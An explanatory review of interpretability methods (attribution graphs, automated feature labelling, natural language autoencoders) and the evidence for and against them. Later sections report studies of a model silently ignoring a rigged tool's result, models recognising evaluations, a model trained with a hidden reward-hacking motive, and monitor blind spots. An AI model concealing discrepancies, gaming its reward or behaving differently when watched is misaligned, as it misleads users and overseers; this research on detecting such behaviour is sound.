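The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers test it by intervening on the original. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento",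 the capital of California. This is strong evidence that an intermediate step representing the state affects the answer.

Other parts of such tests are less informative. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the useful check is whether the later, indirect effects match too. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

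Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a correlation of 0.72. In a separate test, the substitute predicted the effects of interventions fairly well a few layers later, but much worse after many layers.

### How far one graph reaches

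Anthropic's researchers informally estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published diagrams all come from these successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that even in these cases, their discoveries covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Researchers from several organisations have since reproduced and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). The method still produces only local explanations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that the substitute behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

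Features may not recur where we would expect them to. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, so a box labelled "say 'during'" might stand for different features from one diagram to the next.

A transcoder also has fixed connections that don't depend on the prompt, which could in principle explain how the model works across all prompts. But many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so they have no effect. The researchers had more success when they looked only at addition. For instance, they found that features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed into features for answers ending in 5.

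The order of the steps in a diagram depends partly on the tool used to make it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph based on a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This made the diagram much easier to read, but hid a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. If that process also happens in the original model, the simpler diagram shows the wrong sequence.

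### Who decides what goes in a box?

Much of a finished diagram depends on the judgement of the person who drew it. In the acronym example, the prompt was about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. For the Dallas prompt, they grouped a feature for law and government in Texas under "Texas". In another diagram, the group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him.

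These choices are reasonable, but another researcher could make different ones. Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective", and none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. As a safeguard, researchers can fix the groups and labels before running any interventions, as Lindsey and colleagues did, so that the results can't influence those choices.

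Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours, which is a strong reason to automate it. Birardi and Paulo (2026) do so with fixed rules in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. For the Dallas prompt, their program tests each feature on a few related sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". It records which words activate the feature most and merges features that have the same role and name.

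They compared the result with a diagram that people had made of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. To test both, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the 49 other states:

| | Groups made by hand | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
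| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

Random sets of features never worked, so both ways of grouping capture something real. One grouping has over 20 times as many features as the other, yet they did about equally well. This suggests that a successful intervention can't show which grouping is right. The comparison was also only partly between people and a program, because a program made the groups for the 49 other states in both cases.

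The automatic groups worked less well on some other topics. Birardi and Paulo redirected the answer in 73% of swaps between US states and 78% of those between book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Its program groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and promote the same outputs, and a language model then labels each group. To score a label, another language model uses it to predict how the group behaves. On questions about state capitals, the automatic labels were about as good as human ones for predicting what drives a group (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and better for predicting what it promotes (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favoured the automatic labels, because the program kept the best-scoring of several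 candidates. A person also had to choose the number of groups.

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to do the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature based on five texts that activate it, then sort the descriptions into named groups. This cost about five cents for a small graph. On 100 two-step questions about the capitals of states and countries, the method produced a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method failed to group, and in the third it contained none.

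This result is impressive, but the task was easy because GPT-5 mini was also given the question and the model's most likely answers. It could presumably have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to guess which group to look for. Patel and colleagues therefore tested whether the groups affected the model's answer. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

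They also compared their method with human annotations of 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for the human Groups' automatic counterparts of similar size, and 67% of the time for the human groups. But this test favours a method that groups features by their descriptions. People also consider where a feature sits in the network and what it connects to, information the pipeline does not use. On arithmetic questions, the pipeline's labels were too coarse to capture the known steps of the calculation.

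Cheap annotation may be most useful for deciding where to look. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose the ten most interesting. After human review, two of these seemed worth presenting. In one, the text said a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model being studied continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, perhaps because the model was already working towards the name of a river.

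### Can non-specialists follow these pictures?

For *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a website that shows heatmaps, a three-dimensional PCA plot and circuit graphs for a seven-billion-parameter language model. A second model writes an explanation of each picture. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most of them with little or moderate experience of language models, used the site for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages.

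The novices got 95% right, those with moderate experience 98%, and the experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the site lowered the barriers for beginners. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences between the groups. Everyone saw the written explanations, so we can't tell how much the text helped. Participants often relied on the person running the session for context.

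They gave the PCA plot a median clarity rating of 5 out of 5, but the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them. They found it easier to explore small parts of the circuit one at a time. The PCA plot's high rating is not evidence that it conveyed more about the model, because a clear plot can still leave out the dimensions that matter.

The site also checks its explanations against the data behind each picture, and 96% to 98% of the claims about circuits passed. These checks don't test whether the circuit graph is true of the model. The graph may well be a crude approximation, because the transcoder behind it has only 512 features per layer. The checks can also be lenient. The checker accepted a claim that early layers break down the basic elements of the text, partly because this is a "well-established general principle". Another claim, about a heatmap, was that the word "The" was influential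 because it "set the formal tone". The checker marked the whole claim as verified because the word's score was high enough, although the score is not evidence about tone.

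## Do written labels say what a neuron or feature does?

A circuit diagram is only useful if the labels on its boxes are right. Large models have too many neurons and features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have language models do it. The standard procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model.

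Their program runs a large amount of text through GPT-2 and collects the passages that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 sees these passages with the neuron's activation for each token, and writes a short label such as "days of the week". It then has to work backwards, using only the label to predict the neuron's activation for each token in a set of test passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations:

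r = cov(a, â) / (σₐ σ_â)

Here a stands for the actual activations and â for the predicted ones, cov is their covariance, and each σ is a standard deviation. A score of 1 means the actual and predicted activations rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activations.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse labels than people did.

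### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The score depends heavily on the choice of test passages. Bills and colleagues typically used five passages that activated the neuron very strongly and five random ones.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for hurricanes, 5 for other bad weather such as drizzle or fog, and 0 for everything else. The passages that activate it most are all about hurricanes, so GPT-4 labels it "hurricanes". It then predicts 10 for hurricanes and 0 for everything else. If we count one activation per passage, the label gets these scores:

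| Test passages | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 about hurricanes, 5 not about weather | 1.00 |
| 5 about hurricanes, 5 about other bad weather, 5 not about weather | 0.87 |
| 1 about hurricanes, 49 about other bad weather, 50 not about weather | 0.29 |

The top row resembles the standard test, because random passages rarely mention the weather. Adding five passages about drizzle and fog barely lowers the score, even though the label leads to wrong predictions for all five. The bottom row is more realistic if drizzle and fog come up far more often than hurricanes. The label "bad weather, especially hurricanes" could score 1 in all three tests.

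People who had seen feature images did badly on moderately strong activations for much the same reason. One remedy is to use examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The program in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, then shows a language model examples from across the bands, including documents that don't activate the feature. It tests the resulting label by having the model predict which band each of 50 documents came from.

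### Labels that are too broad

A label can also cover too much. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 10,000 mentions 2001, five random passages have a 0.05% chance of including it, so the standard test will almost never reveal the mistake.

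The researchers checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. On average, only 64% of these activated the neuron. They also searched for text that did activate the neuron, and the labels covered only half of the activating phrases in their tests. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia.

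These were supposed to be the best labels, so the results are discouraging. Part of the problem is that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, which a short label can't accurately describe.

### Units with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Google showed how easily people can miss these extra meanings. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In a dataset from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they were statements that began with a date and described an event. In a sample of novels, they included sentences about people taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had searched only one of these collections could have given the neuron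 a simple and convincing label.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets chosen using random directions in the activations, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

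Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to where sentences fall in BERT's activation space. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection also covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences for a direction differ between collections. However, some directions tracked a word consistently across collections. The researchers recommend testing a label on several datasets.

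Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to separate such mixtures into features with one meaning each. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that the usual tests can miss features that still have several meanings. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. A random set of test passages will probably mention neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score for predicting that the feature will be inactive.

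Zhang and Wang's alternative, called DAME, gives a language model the label and three passages that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly. The model has to put all three in the right order, and guessing would succeed 17% of the time. To check the method, they compared the correct description of each of 80 artificial features with one that swapped the causes of moderate and strong activation. DAME favoured the correct description for all 80 features. A test based on predicting activation levels did so for 67, and tests that only check whether a feature is active did so for at most 22.

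They then evaluated more than 600 autoencoders. The language model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small and wasn't significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder. A low score could also mean that the label was bad, not that the feature had several meanings. However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in 210 autoencoders with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as judge. If the most active features are harder to label, errors will affect a disproportionate share of any explanation that uses them.

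An autoencoder can also split one concept across several features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that respond to different, arbitrary selections of mathematical terms. Each looks like a feature for mathematics when examined alone, but suppressing only one would leave much of the concept in place. In a related problem, called feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in some arbitrary cases, where another feature is active instead. Kim and colleagues built a tool that displays similar features side by side, and three experts used it to look for such problems in a set of 16,384 features. The tool also helps users distinguish an incoherent feature from a coherent one with a bad label, which a single score can't do.

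### Good scores for random networks

Researchers often use the average score of an autoencoder's labels as evidence that it has found meaningful features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, which marks some tokens in each passage and asks a language model whether the marked tokens fit the label.

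The scores for the random networks were often similar to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. This was possible because even a random network processes the same word fairly consistently, so a feature can respond to that word. When each token instead got new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

A high average score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The labels can still be right, since "the word 'river'" could be an accurate label for a feature of a random network. Autoencoders may also find more in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, whereas those in random networks continued to respond to one or a few, a difference the average score didn't capture.

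This conclusion is narrower than the one from the similar 2018 test of heatmaps, in which some of the heatmaps themselves stayed the same. Here the features and labels could differ completely and still get the same average score.

The tests can contain clues to the right answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for the features of many models. In tests on GPT-2 features, passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and those that didn't had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks was right 90% of the time on 500 new features. The language models that had read the labels were right 84% of the time.

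There is no evidence that the language models took this shortcut. Removing the clue didn't change the score of the one model Chen tested this way, and Chen didn't show that published rankings were wrong. In a fairer test with natural passages, another model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.33 on average when it used the correct labels, and at 0.01 when it used labels from other features. Labels do convey some information about a feature, but much less than a score of 84% suggests.

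### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Even a label that perfectly describes what activates a neuron may not explain the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron makes the model more likely to capitalise the next word or helps it count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons had the effects their labels suggested. For instance, if a neuron represents years, its activation should affect how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the neuron's activation with its value from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no sign of the expected effects, even for neurons whose labels had high scores. The concepts may be spread over many neurons, in which case changing one would do little.

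Features with different labels can also have nearly the same effect. In an autoencoder for a small Pythia model, Zhang and Wang found one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessive words such as "whose". Labels based on these inputs would suggest different roles, but adding either feature to prompts where neither was active usually made the model more likely to continue with "aim".

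One solution is to describe a feature's effects as well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly with labels from two methods that use the feature's influence on the output. Combinations of all three best described both what activates a feature and what effects it has. The output-based labels were often more abstract, and sometimes the two kinds of label together suggested a meaning that neither conveyed alone. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adjusting a feature mainly needs to know its effects.

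*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses connections inside the model to label features. Its simpler method, WeightLens, finds tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature and keeps those that activate it in a test. It doesn't need a language model to write the label, and it matches or beats existing methods for features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

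For other features, CircuitLens samples 100 passages from across the range of activation and traces which earlier tokens and features contributed to each activation. It then groups passages with similar causes, has a language model describe each group, and combines the descriptions into a label. If different circuits activate a feature for Socrates and for Los Angeles, the label should include both meanings. CircuitLens can also identify the output tokens that the feature influenced. But it relies on transcoders, so it can miss whatever they fail to reproduce.

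### Testing labels before accepting them

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a label as a hypothesis. GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a feature, writes new text to test each one, and checks how strongly the text activates the feature. It then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation, or tries another test. The final label can include several meanings if more than one explanation passes.

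This process can correct labels that are too broad. Neuronpedia's method labelled one feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature at all, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared the two methods on three models, using four layers per model and ten features per layer. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from a label activates the feature, rose from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well the label predicts activations on existing text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

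A label can score well on generative accuracy even if it is incomplete. In the weather example, "hurricanes" would get a perfect score because every text about a hurricane activates the neuron. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably a better guide to how much more a reader would learn.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tests to train a model that writes labels. The model receives a feature's direction and proposes several labels. Another language model writes texts to match each label, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. Training then makes the more successful labels more likely and the others less likely. The researchers ran two rounds of this, using the improved model to propose labels in the second.

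In one case, Neuronpedia labelled a feature "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text written from that label didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer identified the programming language Dart and several of its components, and the resulting text activated the feature strongly. Because that text mentioned many of the components at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

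He et al. tested two layers in each of three models. SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six comparisons, about 3 to 9 percentage points above the best labels from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also usually did best at describing inputs and effects. Its training rewards a label based on the single text that activates the feature most, so it does little to encourage labels that cover moderate activations or a second meaning.

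### Do people and language models agree?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2023 procedure to image models and compared its results with people's. Their program divides each photograph into 16 patches, and one model captions each patch. A language model then uses the captions to label a feature and to predict its activation for patches of other photographs.

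The researchers surveyed 21 people and excluded five whose labels were missing or very vague, leaving 16. Participants looked at bird photographs marked with the activations of two features, one for branches and one for water. They described what each feature responded to, then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high for every patch in ten more photographs.

The language model's predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. The participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63, although they saw the photographs and the language model saw only captions. Photographs that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the language model, with a correlation of 0.62. But this result comes from only 14 photographs, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

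The survey only weakly supports using language models in place of people, because both of its features had an obvious meaning and most features in the study were much harder to label. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, the average score for the automatic labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These averages did not correlate strongly with other common measures of how interpretable an autoencoder is, so researchers could reach different conclusions by choosing a different measure.

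Most participants correctly identified branches and water, but they found it much harder to predict the activations. Their scores also varied widely, especially for water, even though their descriptions of the feature were often similar.

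## Can a model's internal state be translated into prose?

A label describes one neuron or feature, but a language model computes thousands of numbers for every token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method developed at Anthropic that turns one layer's activations for one token into a few short paragraphs of English.

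Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder converts activations into a code and then rebuilds them from it, but the code is ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the research paper is worded more cautiously.

### From activation to text and back

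An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first is the verbaliser, which has a fixed prompt asking it to explain a vector. The researchers insert the activation into this prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes an explanation. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

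L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, ĥ is the reconstruction, and E stands for the average over many activations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would give an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction would give 1.

Unmodified copies of the model can't do this. The verbaliser has never had to read an activation as if it were a word, so it writes nonsense. Both copies were therefore first trained on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of texts cut off at random points. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. Claude was prompted to imagine what a language model must be "thinking" about at the point where the text stops, but it saw only the text,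 so its summaries were guesses about the activations.

The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. The researchers then trained the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that led to better reconstructions, and kept adjusting the reconstructor to match. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for straying from the verbaliser's initial style keep the text in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

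The explanations also became more informative during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy based on explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. An NLA also uses a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains. The researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

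### Activation oracles

The main alternative is an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training is supervised, so researchers need activations and questions whose answers they already know. For instance, they can prompt a model to behave in a certain way and then train the oracle to answer questions about that behaviour from the model's activations.

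An oracle is convenient when we know what to ask, but it would have been hard to think of the right question when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to the user as Russian long before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

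A question can also give the oracle a hint. If we ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. The researchers note that their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

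### The calculator that returned 492

In one test of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that result. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

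They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

This is good evidence that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The graph is weaker evidence about deception, because features for the endings of numbers don't show whether the model was hiding something or relying on its own arithmetic. The researchers' interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on where the references to deception appeared in the generated text.

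### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

An NLA also lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned the rhyme.

The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's real activation at the line break. If the explanation was right about the plan, this change should have made the model plan a different rhyme.

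The edit worked about half the time. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

Adding the numbers for "mouse" might make any model write "mouse", even one without a plan. A second test partly addresses this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always chose an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and adjusted the activation in the same way. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the change in wording hadn't introduced any numbers. The behaviour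 on this prompt was brittle, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How much of the text is true?

The explanations of the rabbit couplet also included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. To find out how common such confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the explanations' claims about each text. Haiku judged 64% of claims about themes to be supported, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention.

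False claims did not become less common with training. This is surprising because deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should have favoured true claims. But the difference was noisy, and the effect on reconstruction was an unreliable test of any single claim. Claims that appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for recurring themes.

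Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, the share of such claims rose as the reconstructions improved.

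One of their texts gave the real name of a singer known as Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly indicated that a person's real name was coming up, but it offered several invented names. This mix of correct category and invented detail is typical, and it helps explain why an explanation full of false claims can still be useful. A language model that read only the explanations from the four released NLAs could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

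The text also depends systematically on the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". At the most informative token, 80% to 87% of the verbalisers' explanations for four open models included the expected fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. In cases where the activation for the third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the expected answer on its own, the combination still did so 77% to 82% of the time.

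### Claims about what the model is thinking

We can check an NLA's claims about the input by reading the input. There is no similar record for checking its claims about what the model suspects or intends, which are the claims people most want from it.

For example, safety testers worry that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and looked for explanations that referred to an evaluation, counting a response if it had at least one. Anthropic reported signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

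The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed the conditions. The measure tended to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they shifted the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they shifted them away from it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these results show some internal state that differs between tests and normal use. But they point out that a state representing artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format would respond to the changes in the same way. The description of that state as a belief about being tested comes from the verbaliser, and none of the three checks addresses whether that description is correct.

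Researchers can get around the problem by giving a model a known hidden motive and testing whether an investigator can find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An AI agent that investigated this model without access to its training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools. This is encouraging because the NLA's own training texts contained nothing about the motive. The success rate is still low, however, and if a model develops a hidden motive by itself, researchers won't have a known answer to check the explanation against.

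*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) examines whether a hint caused a model's answer, a simpler fact about the model's processing that can be verified. Denamganaï gave multiple-choice questions to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with and without a hint such as a professor's opinion. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer. In a matching set of prompts, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway.

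A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, could partly distinguish the two cases. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contained relevant information, but none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question and its topic.

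Denamganaï examined only one token position, so explanations of other positions might have mentioned the hint. He also tested an activation oracle for Gemma, which did no better. However, he gave it only the general request "Describe this text," and a direct question about the hint might have worked.

The same NLAs had trouble even with facts plainly stated in the input. Denamganaï used a language model to write a short true account of each of about 95 conversations, then created up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A false version might describe a time-travelling adventure instead of a reality-shifting one. Another language model then had to pick out the true account.

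Some false versions can be recognised without any evidence, so he also ran the test with explanations from the wrong conversation and used the result as a baseline. The right explanations closed only 12% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed nearly all of the gap. But the explanations were much more useful for identifying which of several conversations an account described.

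### Good reconstructions from implausible text

Denamganaï cites a robustness experiment from the summer of 2026 which shows that the reconstruction score depends little on truth. Two researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and varied the summaries used in the warm start. For one version, they asked Claude to write implausible descriptions of the texts.

| | Normal warm start | Implausible warm start |
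|---|---|---|
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two versions ended up with almost the same FVE, but one had more than ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the normal version's claims less plausible and the other's only slightly more plausible.

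One likely reason is that even the implausible summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. *some observations about nla explanations*, a May 2026 blog post about the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, reports that most of the NLA's explanations have three parts, the last of which describes the final token. Removing that part damaged the reconstruction much more than removing the first two, which had little effect. The reconstructor may therefore get much of its score from one correct word and a general impression of the topic.

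The robustness experiment used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's original recipe. The NLA for Opus 4.6 produces far more plausible claims, so the results may not apply to larger models. One result was more positive. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary in the warm start, reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. Training seems to remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor at all, but it can leave false text that helps a little.

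### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this weakness is built into the method, because a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. In their hypothetical example, an explanation states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If we replaced the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

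Šekrst and Geld address an apparent counterexample, the edits to the rhyme and the reward, in which changing a few words in an explanation changed what the model did. They say the new words made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and the experiment then showed what that activation does. The evidence came from observing the model's behaviour, and a high reconstruction score would not have provided it.

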